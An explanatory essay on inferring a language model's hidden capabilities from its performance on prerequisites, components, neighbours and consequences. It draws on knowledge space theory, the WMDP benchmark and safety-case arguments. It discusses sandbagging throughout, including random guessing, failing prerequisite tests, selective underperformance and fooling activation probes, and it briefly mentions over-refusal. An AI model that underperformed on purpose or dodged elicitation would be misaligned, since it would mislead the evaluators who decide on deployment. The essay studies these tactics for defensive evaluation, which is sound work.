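# Inferring a Language Model's Hidden Capabilities from What It Knows About Related Things

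## What is a hidden capability, and what counts as a related fact?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, and government institutes sometimes run their own tests. These tests can miss a hidden capability, which is something the model can do that its testers have not managed to bring out. Testers can look for one indirectly by asking the model about closely related topics, where it answers freely, and inferring from those answers what else it can probably do.

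In a harmless example, a model answers graduate questions on refraction, the geometry of spheres, cloud physics and the halos that ice crystals make around the moon. The testers then give it a benchmark on rainbows. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets anyone compare different models' results. Each question on the rainbow benchmark has four choices, and the model gets 25 per cent right, the score expected from guessing. Knowledge of rainbows is the target, which means the capability or piece of knowledge whose presence is in doubt. The optics and cloud physics are related knowledge, which bears on the target and which testers can examine openly.

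Five different situations could lie behind the 25 per cent.

- The model refuses. A refusal is a reply that openly declines the question. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and the habit can spread to harmless requests that merely look dangerous, which Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, call over-refusal. Anyone who read the replies would notice. The score need not show it, for instance if the scoring program fills in a random letter wherever it finds none.
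- The model sandbags, which means that it underperforms on an evaluation in a way that conceals what it can do. The word comes from competitive sport, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*: a sandbagger plays below their real ability to gain an advantage later. Here the model could pick out the right answers and picks letters at random instead.
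- Unlearning has suppressed the knowledge. Unlearning is training that developers give a finished model to make it lose chosen knowledge. It may erase the knowledge, or it may only block the way from the knowledge to the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues point to a growing body of work in which many such techniques turn out to do the latter.
- The testers elicited badly. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, from rewording the question to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Wording alone can matter. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give the example of asking a model to complete "Obama is a" with a profession, where "Obama worked as a" might have drawn out the right word.
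- The model really does not know about rainbows. Perhaps its training text hardly mentioned them, or perhaps the developers removed those pages beforehand, a practice called data filtering.

A score of 25 per cent does not distinguish between these explanations, and more than one can be true at once, since a model may refuse questions that it could not have answered anyway. The list is probably incomplete. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that a model may underperform because it learned from human writing and imitates what a person would answer, even where it could do better. A model that sandbags by guessing at random would also score about 25 per cent. A score far below that would be more informative, because a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them so consistently.

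Whether a model lacks an answer or is withholding it matters little when the questions are about rainbows. It would matter a great deal if they were about making a pathogen, because only real ignorance would be reassuring.

Researchers disagree about how much intention sandbagging requires. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, define it as deliberate underperformance by a model that retains the capability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes it as strategic, something models do where it may be in their interests. But its example is a model with instructions in its system prompt (the standing text an operator puts before a conversation) to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might give away dangerous information, so the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. A company could also deliberately hide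 a model's abilities from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. The wide sense of the word, which leaves open whose purpose the underperformance serves, is more useful for testers because the score misleads them either way.

### Capability, performance, propensity and knowledge

A model's performance is what it did on some occasion. Its capability is harder to determine because it concerns occasions that may never happen. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. An untouched glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough. Similarly, a model has a capability because of how it would do on tasks of varying difficulty, whether or not anyone sets them.

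On this view, a benchmark average is a poor measure of capability. Voudouris and colleagues imagine someone with no theory of heat who wants to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. The person dips in some unlabelled glass tubes, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, finds that five of the eight indicators react, and reports a temperature of 62.5 per cent. This figure rises with hotter tea, but it depends on which indicators were available and gives no basis for predicting anything outside the range they cover.

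Their alternative is to estimate a function, *p*(*v* | π, θ), where *v* is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer about rainbows, θ is the model's fixed properties, and π is the features of the situation. Some of these features increase the task's demands. For example, a question about light that reflects twice inside a raindrop is harder than one about light that reflects once. Other features change the incentives, such as a line in the prompt warning that high-scoring models will be withdrawn. A capability is a disposition whose expression varies with the demands, while a propensity is one whose expression varies with the incentives. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes this as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

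The notation helps to sort the five explanations. If the model is really ignorant, *p* stays low whatever the incentives. If it is sandbagging, θ is good enough for the questions, but *p* is low because of the incentives during the test. Refusal is also a matter of propensity. Unlearning changes θ, but it is still disputed whether it changes the part that holds the knowledge or only the part that governs its use. Poor elicitation fits less neatly, because awkward wording is neither a demand of the subject nor an incentive. Voudouris and colleagues allow that π may have other dimensions of this kind, including prompt ambiguity and time to deliberate.

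Whether a capability is present also depends on which system the claim is about. If a company puts a filter between its model and the public that blocks every answer on some topic, the product lacks the capability, but the model inside it still has it.

A definition of capability should also require reliability and an attempt. One correct answer may be luck, or the answer key may have been in the model's training text. A low score is weak evidence if the model was not attempting the task. So a model has a capability if there are some circumstances in which it reliably succeeds when its output is an attempt at the task. We can look for an attempt in how the model's answers change, without assuming anything about an inner life. If a question about the size of a rainbow replaces raindrops with glass beads, the correct answer changes, and the answer of a model that is working on the problem should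 change too. If only the wording changes, its answer should stay the same. A model that replies "C" to everything fails this check, so its score hardly measures what it can do with rainbows.

Greenblatt and colleagues similarly distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that elicits it, so the same capability can be hidden from an auditor but known to the developer.

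Their definition leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would reveal. That is too narrow for most safety purposes, because people who have a copy of the model can fine-tune it. But including these abilities makes hidden capabilities harder to identify, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new abilities, and when a score rises afterwards it is not always clear which has happened. A handful of examples is unlikely to teach a model all of atmospheric optics, but ten thousand might, and there is no sharp boundary in between.

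This makes methods for finding hidden capabilities hard to check, because nobody knows which ones, if any, an ordinary model has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built password-locked models, which are trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They trained these models on a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a weak model's answers to the same kind of prompt without it. In one case, they trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to imitate a one-billion-parameter model on programming tasks whenever the password was missing. Experimenters can then try an elicitation method without the password and compare the result with how the model performs when they supply it. However, the researchers added the lock themselves, and a model that came to sandbag in some other way might not resemble a password-locked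 one.

Knowledge is narrower than capability. For example, planning where to stand to photograph a rainbow over a particular church is a capability that draws on the knowledge that a rainbow's radius is about 42 degrees. Whether a model "knows" anything is itself a philosophical question. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) notes that people readily assume a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, and turns to tacit knowledge, which a system can have without explicit rules, to try to justify such claims.

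In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use a definition that is more practical for measurement, in which knowledge of a fact is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and take the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They average this share over different phrasings of the question. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a radius of 60 degrees, 0.3 to 42 degrees (the right answer), 0.2 to 22 degrees and 0.1 to 90 degrees. An ordinary test would score it zero because its top answer is wrong. But the right answer scores higher than two of the three wrong ones, so the model's knowledge of the fact is two thirds, where 1 is perfect.

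An external score for an answer uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. An internal score can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the question to the reply. To get an internal score, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts something from the activations, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score ranks the answers better, by a clear margin, than any external score does. A model can meet this definition without sandbagging, because the knowledge may simply fail to reach the output.

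### Four kinds of related knowledge

A prerequisite is something a system must know or be able to do before it can have the target capability. For example, working out why a rainbow has the radius it has requires knowing that light bends when it enters water. A component is a step within the target task. Calculating the rainbow's radius involves following a ray as it bends into the drop, reflects off the back and bends again on the way out, and a tester can ask about each of those steps separately. Similarly, being able to read is a prerequisite for cooking from a recipe, while chopping the onions is a component of it.

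A neighbour is a fact from the same field as the target, and usually appears in the same books, but neither depends on the other. Facts about moon halos are neighbours of facts about rainbows. A consequence follows from the target. If the target is that a rainbow has a radius of 42 degrees, one consequence is that a person on level ground sees no rainbow when the sun is higher than 42 degrees. This is why there are no rainbows around noon in a southern summer.

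These labels describe how facts in the subject depend on one another, but a model may have learned those facts in some other way. Deriving the 42 degrees requires knowledge of refraction, while reciting the figure takes only one sentence in the training text. Similarly, a model could have picked up the fact about the noon sun from a photography guide without understanding the reason for it. A tester therefore has to decide whether the target is the recited fact or the ability to work it out before calling anything a prerequisite or a consequence.

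### From related knowledge to the target

Even a well-run direct test leaves a gap that related knowledge might fill. Passing the test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do, but failing it establishes very little, because another prompt might have done better. Jiang and colleagues make this point about facts, and it holds for skills too. Safety decisions usually need an upper bound, a limit on what the model can do, and Redwood Research even defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces one.

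Failure on related knowledge can put an upper bound on a model's hidden capability. If a model cannot predict which way light bends on entering water, it presumably cannot derive the shape of a rainbow, and no clever prompt about rainbows will change that. This inference is strongest when the missing knowledge is a prerequisite or component of the capability, and weak when it is only a neighbouring fact, since plenty of people understand rainbows and have never heard of a moon halo. The bound also holds only if the failure is real. A model that sandbags on rainbows might sandbag on refraction as well, in which case the upper bound would rest on a second misleading score.

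Success on a consequence of the target fact can give a lower bound on what the model knows about the target. For example, a model that correctly predicts whether a rainbow will appear for unfamiliar positions of the sun must have learned the 42-degree angle or something equivalent, whatever it scored on the benchmark. Success on prerequisites, components and neighbours only gives reason to suspect that the model knows the target. Language models tend to do better on easy questions than on hard ones, so it is unusual for a model to answer hard questions all around a subject but fail easy ones within it. How unusual this is depends on how often models that aren't hiding capabilities show the same gap.

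Voudouris and colleagues recommend this kind of inference for abilities that can't be tested safely. They would vary the demands across harmless tasks that share their structure with the dangerous one, measure how performance changes, and extrapolate, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it fails. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also holds that predicting how a system will do on new tasks requires estimating the variables behind its scores, including its capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues concede that the difficulty lies in finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks really share. There is no theory of what makes a question hard for a language model comparable to the one engineers have for what makes steel fail.

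## What does passing or failing a prerequisite test prove?

Teachers have to infer what a student knows from a few answers, because they can't ask about everything. Some of these inferences are fairly safe. For example, a student who can't add fractions won't be able to solve equations full of them. Doignon and Falmagne (1985) founded knowledge space theory, a mathematical theory of such inferences. Its logic also applies to language models, with some complications.

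### Knowledge spaces

The theory begins with a domain, which is a set of items (questions or types of problem). A test-taker's knowledge state is the set of items they can solve, which is more detailed than a score. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) describe a domain of 37 algebra items in which 217 different knowledge states contain exactly 25 items. A test that only counted right answers would give test-takers in all 217 states the same score. They offer the theory as an alternative to methods such as item response theory, which usually describe a test-taker by a single number.

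A surmise relation links the items. We write *p* ≼ *q* if we can infer that someone who can solve *q* can also solve *p*. This is usually because *p* is a prerequisite of *q*, but not always. *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces* (Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a student who can name five of the nine judges on the US Supreme Court. This student most likely knows who the vice president is, though neither fact is a prerequisite for the other.

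Not every set of items is a possible knowledge state. A state has to be closed under prerequisites, which means that if it contains an item, it also contains everything that the item requires. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, write the condition for a set *K* to be a state as follows, for all items *p* and *q*:

(*q* ∈ *K* and *p* ≼ *q*) ⇒ *p* ∈ *K*

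Take a domain of four items about light in the sky:

- A: say which way light bends on entering water
- B: calculate how far it bends
- C: work out the radius of a rainbow
- D: describe the halo that ice crystals make around the moon

Suppose A is a prerequisite of B, B is a prerequisite of C, and D is unrelated to the others. Four items make 16 possible sets, but only eight contain all the prerequisites of their items: ∅, {A}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. For instance, {C, D} is not a state, because working out the radius (C) requires A and B.

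Now suppose C is the target and a tester can ask only about the other three items. If test-takers get an item right exactly when they can solve it, each answer rules out some of the eight states.

| Answer | States that remain | How many include C |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong | ∅, {D} | 0 of 2 |
| A right | {A}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} | 2 of 6 |
| B wrong | ∅, {A}, {D}, {A, D} | 0 of 4 |
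| B right | {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} | 2 of 4 |
| D wrong | ∅, {A}, {A, B}, {A, B, C} | 1 of 4 |
| D right | {D}, {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} | 1 of 4 |

Before the model answers any questions, two of the eight states include C. A wrong answer on A or B rules C out. A right answer on B doesn't prove C, but C is now in half of the remaining states. The answer on D, moon halos, makes no difference, since C is in a quarter of the states either way. In practice, a neighbour like D gives a little evidence about C, because a model trained on text about halos has usually been trained on text about rainbows too. The list of states misses this because it doesn't include how common each state is.

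Prerequisites can rule out many more states in larger domains. Falmagne and colleagues report that an expert teacher spent about seven hours answering questions of the form "would a student who failed this also fail that?" about 24 algebra problems. Those answers reduced the number of possible states from 16,777,216 to 312.

This simple version of the theory gives each item exactly one set of prerequisites, which Falmagne and colleagues call "certainly absurd in general". A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns might know determinants, matrix inversion, or how to add and subtract the equations until only one unknown is left. Similarly, working out a rainbow's radius means finding the angle at which the rays leaving a drop bunch together, which can be done with calculus or by tracing a few hundred rays one at a time.

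The full theory therefore allows an item several alternative sets of prerequisites, and a state that contains the item must include at least one complete set. Failing a calculus test doesn't rule out the rainbow, but failing on both calculus and ray-by-ray calculation might. Calculus is then what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) explains as a necessary part of some condition that is itself sufficient but not necessary. One route to the target needs calculus, but other routes don't. A tester who knows only the route that needs it can easily mistake such a condition for a prerequisite.

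### Slips and lucky guesses

People make careless mistakes on items they can solve, and they sometimes guess right on items they can't. The probabilistic version of the theory therefore gives each item *q* a careless error rate, β, and a lucky guess rate, η. The chance of a right answer is 1 − β if *q* is in the test-taker's state, and η if it isn't. Falmagne and colleagues estimated careless error rates of between 13 and 44 per cent for five mathematics problems, using the answers of 397 New York high school students. Time pressure may explain part of this, since the students had 40 minutes for 24 problems.

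In the rainbow example, suppose that all eight states are equally likely at first, that the careless error rate is 10 per cent, and that the questions have four choices, so that a guess succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A wrong answer on B has a probability of 0.1 in each of the four states that contain B and 0.75 in each of the four that don't. Two of the states that contain B also contain C, so the probability of C after a wrong answer is

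(2 × 0.1) / (4 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.2 / 3.4 ≈ 6 per cent.

Without noise, the probability of C is zero after a wrong answer on B and 50 per cent after a right one. With noise, a wrong answer no longer rules out C, and the probability after a right answer falls to 39 per cent. Doignon and Falmagne advise against multiple-choice questions altogether, because lucky guesses would make the results practically useless.

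Despite this noise, a schoolchild's knowledge state is useful for predicting answers to questions that weren't asked, though the predictions are far from certain. Doignon and Falmagne describe a check on ALEKS, a teaching program based on the theory. Each assessment included one extra question that the program didn't use to work out the student's state. Across 125,786 assessments in elementary school mathematics, the correlation between the predicted and actual answers was 0.58 on one measure and 0.80 on a second measure that tends to give high values. A perfect prediction would score 1.

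Asking more questions can reduce the effect of careless errors, because the theory assumes that, for a given state, an error on one item doesn't make an error on another more likely. If the error rate is 10 per cent, someone who can calculate refraction will get all five of a set of refraction questions wrong only once in 100,000 attempts on average. Extra questions don't help with a model that is sandbagging, because it can fail five questions on purpose as easily as one.

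### The arguments from failure and from success

With its premises written out, the argument from failure goes like this:

1. A system can have the target only if it has the prerequisite.
2. A system that has the prerequisite would pass the test.
3. This model failed the test.
4. Therefore this model does not have the target.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one of them is that a system with the prerequisite would pass the test. This premise is easy to overlook because in everyday speech we use "failed the test on refraction" to mean "doesn't understand refraction". The premise is false for any model that refuses to answer, sandbags or misunderstands the question.

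The argument from success starts from the same claim about the target:

1. A system can have the target only if it has the prerequisite.
2. A system that lacks the prerequisite would fail the test.
3. This model passed the test.
4. Therefore this model has the prerequisite.

Passing a prerequisite test doesn't prove that the model has the target capability, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz, 1997) gives the example of a lottery, which nobody can win without a ticket, though having a ticket doesn't guarantee a win.

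The argument that a model has the target capability also needs the premise that the prerequisites tested are jointly sufficient, meaning that any system with all of them has the target. Sufficiency is hard to establish even for simple things. Swartz quotes a textbook that lists five conditions as sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player: it works, the batteries are good, the earphones are plugged in, the tape has music on it, and you press the right buttons. Swartz's students pointed out that the listener also must not be deaf, has to be wearing the earphones or sitting close to them, and must not die before the music starts. Swartz sees no practical limit to how many such conditions could be added.

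A model might pass separate tests on refraction, reflection and geometry and still fail to explain a rainbow, because it can't combine them in the right order or get through a page of algebra without making a sign error. We could add tests for those skills, but we could only know the list was complete by testing the target capability itself.

### How much should a result change our minds?

Few prerequisites are strict enough, and few tests clean enough, for a result to prove whether a model has the target capability. A tester can more realistically ask how much the result should change the probability that it does. Suppose the tester starts with a probability of 30 per cent. Suppose also that models with the capability pass the prerequisite test 95 per cent of the time, while models without it pass 60 per cent of the time, because many models know about refraction but can't apply it to rainbows.

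Imagine 1,000 models like this. Of the 300 that have the target, 285 pass and 15 fail. Of the 700 that don't, 420 pass and 280 fail. So 705 models pass, and 285 of them (about 40 per cent) have the target. Of the 295 that fail, 15 (about 5 per cent) have it. A pass therefore raises the tester's estimate that a model has the target from 30 per cent to about 40, and a fail lowers it to about 5.

Bayes' theorem gives the same results in terms of odds. The odds that a model has the target after the test are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model has the target divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. For a pass this ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. For a fail it is 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth. Failing is much stronger evidence than passing because models that have the target rarely fail.

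If a model fails on purpose, a fail may no longer be evidence against the target. Suppose a model with the target deliberately fails half the time, so that it passes 47.5 per cent of the time instead of 95. The likelihood ratio for a fail becomes 0.525 / 0.40, which is greater than one, so a fail raises the probability of the target from 30 to 36 per cent. The table shows the result for other rates of deliberate failure.

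| Tests that a model with the target fails on purpose | Probability of the target after a fail | Probability of the target after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| 6% | 10% | 39% |
| 37% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 25% |
| All | 52% | 0% |

Even a low rate of deliberate failure weakens the test. At 6 per cent, the probability that a failing model has the target is double what it would be with no deliberate failure. At about 37 per cent, the test is worthless, because models with and without the target pass equally often. Above that, a pass is evidence against the target, because we assume that only models with the target fail on purpose, and they now pass less often than models without it.

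Models that lack the target capability might also fail deliberately, for instance because they have learned to avoid the whole subject. If both kinds of model deliberately failed half the time, a pass would again raise the probability to 40 per cent, but a fail would lower it only to 24 per cent. The tester usually doesn't know which situation applies, and so can't tell whether a fail should raise or lower the probability.

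A pass is harder to fake than a failure, because a model can hide its knowledge of refraction but can pass without that knowledge only by guessing. A pass is therefore still good evidence that the model has the prerequisite.

One response to deliberate failure is to choose prerequisites that a model has no reason to hide, such as school physics in the middle of a long, dull exam. But nearly every model passes tests like that. Suppose 99 per cent of models with the target capability pass, and 98 per cent of models without it. A pass then raises the tester's estimate that a model has the capability from 30 per cent to only 30.2. A fail would lower it to about 18 per cent, but only 17 models in 1,000 fail, and a few badly formatted answers could account for most of those failures, so neither result is much use. ALEKS avoids this problem by using the student's earlier answers to choose questions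 that the student has as close as possible to an even chance of getting right.

Testers of language models can't always do the same. A prerequisite hard enough to separate models tends to be closely related to the target capability, so a model with a reason to hide the target also has a reason to hide the prerequisite. The most useful tests would be hard but not obviously connected to the target, and there may be few of them.

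### Does a machine need what a person needs?

Falmagne and colleagues start building their prerequisite orders by asking experienced teachers, who know which problems students tend to fail together. A language model did not learn in a classroom, and it may reach the target by a route that no student takes. Swartz lists several ways of getting from Calgary to Vancouver, including a plane, a train, a bicycle and a horse. Any of them would get you there, so no single one is necessary. A tester who had only seen people fly might wrongly conclude that someone without a plane ticket couldn't make the trip. Likewise, if a model has its own route to the target, failing a human prerequisite does not prove that it lacks the target capability.

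Some of the orders in which people learn skills clearly don't have to apply to machines. Steiner and Hochweber distinguish prerequisites that come from the mathematics of a task from those that only reflect the order in which a school teaches it. Working out the equation of a straight line from its graph involves finding its slope and the point where it crosses the axis, whoever is doing it. But a pupil may fail two topics taught in the same week just because she was ill that week, even if neither topic depends on the other.

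The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between a reason why something is so and a reason for thinking that it is so. If every seminar that Lambert attends is good, his attendance is a reason for thinking that a seminar is good. It is also a reason why the seminar is good if his comments improve it, but not if he just has a knack for picking good seminars. Similarly, being unable to find a slope is a reason why someone can't write the equation of a line, but being unable to name any judges is only a reason for thinking that someone doesn't know the vice president. That inference depends on how people usually learn political facts, and a model that learned from a different mixture of text might know one without the other.

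Cui, Do and Sachan reply in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) that mathematical dependencies come from mathematics, not human psychology. They say that a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 is unlikely to have reasoned its way to the second answer, and may have memorised it or matched a superficial pattern. They accept that a person might fail the prerequisite and pass the target because of a slip, or because the prerequisite question happened to be harder. They think these explanations are less likely for models, which they found often break the expected order.

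This reply is convincing about reasoning, but a model can recite 3 × 3 = 9 without being able to add, just as it can recite the 42 degrees without understanding refraction. So it works only when the target is an ability to handle new cases, such as multiplying long numbers the model has never seen together. This seriously limits its use in safety testing, because a memorised recipe could be as dangerous as one the model has worked out.

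Even for new cases, the reply supports only one premise of the argument from failure, that the target requires the prerequisite. The test may still fail to detect a prerequisite that the model has. For example, the radius of a rainbow depends on how strongly the drops bend light, and is about 42 degrees for water but about 23 degrees for glass beads. A model that gives the right radius for one unfamiliar material after another must be doing something equivalent to the refraction calculation. It could still fail a refraction test that asked for the name of a law or used an unfamiliar convention for measuring angles. Asking for the same thing in several forms, such as a number, a sentence and a short computer program, makes such a failure less likely, provided that the model is trying.

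## How do tests for dangerous knowledge already rely on related facts?

An exam on how to build a weapon would be dangerous to publish, because its answer key would help anyone trying to build the weapon. People who test language models for dangerous knowledge therefore often ask about related facts. A well-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

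### Three kinds of question

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Developers kept most of their tests private, so Li and colleagues wanted one that any researcher could use. They also wanted researchers to be able to test whether an unlearning method removed hazardous knowledge and left other knowledge intact.

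Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest contains textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, and the highest contains instructions for weapons. They take their questions from the middle level, which they describe as precursors (prerequisites), neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Each kind of question supports a different conclusion about the hazardous knowledge itself.

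- **Prerequisites.** Some research has to come before other, more dangerous research. Failure on the earlier work gives an upper bound on the later work, unless the model has memorised a recipe for it.
- **Components.** A cyberweapon has several parts, and the questions ask about them separately. A model that doesn't understand one part can't design the whole alone, but it could still help someone who gets that part elsewhere.
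- **Neighbours.** Some topics in chemistry run from harmless questions to very sensitive ones, and Li and colleagues collected questions from near the boundary. Answers to these support only a statistical guess about the target.

WMDP has no questions about consequences of the hazardous knowledge, because anyone who read such a question with its answer could work backwards to part of that knowledge. Without such questions, even a perfect score on WMDP can't show that a model has the hazardous knowledge.

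A single WMDP score also mixes the three kinds together. Suppose two models both get 60 per cent, one because it misses prerequisites and the other because it misses neighbours. Only the first model's gaps limit what it can do, but we can't tell from the scores which model has those gaps. Li and colleagues sort the questions by subject, which doesn't separate the three kinds.

Li and colleagues write that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Both claims follow from the fact that the test measures prerequisites, but the first holds only if the model answered as well as it could.

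Li and colleagues' one check on their proxy used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models before and after unlearning, and each time the models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. They conclude that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, but this goes further than the evidence. With only 122 questions, chance can move a score by eight or nine points in either direction. The withheld questions also came from the same project and had the same format, so a model that is good at this kind of quiz would do well on both sets. The comparison shows that WMDP scores predict scores on a more sensitive quiz, but it doesn't show that they predict how much a model would help someone with bad intentions.

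Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions in WMDP, while later work usually gives 3,668. According to the project's notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the team removed some computer security questions on 23 April 2024 because they were too long, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The right figure for the current public release is therefore 3,668. The biology part seems to have shrunk from 1,520 questions to 1,273.

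### Right answers without the knowledge

On WMDP's biology questions, a model that knows no biology can score far more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The right answers are often longer, probably because the question writers took more trouble to make them precise.

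O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the four choices without the question. The models scored between 50 and 55 per cent. All three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three random guessers would all be right on about 20. The best model's score is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because its developer gives a training cut-off date earlier than WMDP's release.

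The researchers removed those 405 questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. Some of the removed questions may still have tested knowledge. If only one of the four choices is a true statement about viruses, a model that knows some biology can pick it without seeing the question.

They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the choices together. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with answers like "all of the above", so the researchers left out 197 such questions.

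All the models they tested did much worse on the stricter versions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of them.

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 guessable questions | Robust set (868) | Fill-in set (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own model, trained on unfiltered text | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 64 | 86 | 54 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 89 | 65 | 46 |

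Shortcuts like these make the lower bound too high. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fifth of the questions and picks the longest answer to the rest. If that trick also works 46 per cent of the time on those questions, the model will score about 57 per cent. A tester who assumes the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know would conclude that it knows 42 per cent of the answers, about twice the true figure.

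Inflated scores make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so an upper bound based on them errs on the side of caution, though it might lead a developer to hold back a harmless model. Shortcuts also raise the score that an ignorant model can get. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on text without the relevant documents still got 40 per cent on the full set. If that is roughly what an ignorant model scores when it tries, then a model that sandbags by picking random letters might be caught, because its score of about 25 per cent would be suspiciously low.

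Li and colleagues' unlearned models scored 29 and 31 per cent on the original version of the biology questions, lower than the model trained on very little text about the subject. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways too, but it suggests that an unlearned model is different from one that never learned much about the subject. Unlearning may have disrupted the models' handling of the whole subject, since one of them produced gibberish when Li and colleagues tried to force out an answer.

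The fill-in version gives a better lower bound because a model gets less help from comparing the choices. But its upper bound is worse, because a model that has learned the right answer may still assign a low probability to the examiner's wording of it. A tester who wants both bounds should probably base the lower one on the strict versions and the upper one on the model's best score in any format.

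### Arguments from inability

Developers use test results like these in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument that an AI developer could make. The simplest, called inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer removed every restriction on it.

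The problem is how to show this without asking the model to cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research divides the work into four steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed cyberattack example that fits these steps well.

1. **Specify a risk metric**, which is a measure of the harm in question. Goemans and colleagues ask whether the model would let a technical person with no expertise in security perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
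2. **Construct a proxy task**, which is safe to run and resembles the dangerous task or includes easier components of it. Here the proxies are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises tests finding security flaws, and another tests exploiting them.
3. **Elicit the model's best performance** on the proxy task. For the most serious threats, this means giving the model tools, improving the prompts and fine-tuning it until further effort brings little improvement.
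4. **Extrapolate** from the proxy to the real harm. Goemans and colleagues would compare the model's scores with those of people at different levels of skill, and infer how much it would help a real attacker.

In Clymer and colleagues' version of the argument, a proxy task has to be something a model must be able to do to carry out the dangerous plan.

Clymer and colleagues point out that eliciting a capability by fine-tuning on human demonstrations may fail if the model does the task differently from a human, or if there are too few examples. Redwood Research describes a developer who collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model was holding back on only one of the test tasks, the training may never have discouraged it from doing so.

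Related tasks make this kind of selective sandbagging riskier for the model. Redwood Research argues that sandbagging on a few tasks leaves a noticeable gap in the model's abilities, while sandbagging on many gives ordinary training more chances to remove the behavior. But we can notice a gap only if we know roughly how well the model should do. The post gives the example of a model manipulating its own activations to fool a probe, a task where nobody knows what level of skill to expect.

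Extrapolation is probably the weakest of the four steps because it is the hardest to check. Researchers can test an elicitation method on a password-locked model, whose real ability they know, but they won't let a model attack a real power grid to check whether its exercise scores predicted its ability to do so.

The step looks doubtful even in Goemans and colleagues' careful example. They count the exercises as adequate if falling short on either set would mean that the threat is of no concern. This would be true if every attacker needed the model's help both to find a flaw and to exploit it. But an attacker could read about a published flaw and need help only with exploiting it. A model that is very bad at finding flaws might still provide that help, so falling short on the flaw-finding exercises doesn't rule out the threat.

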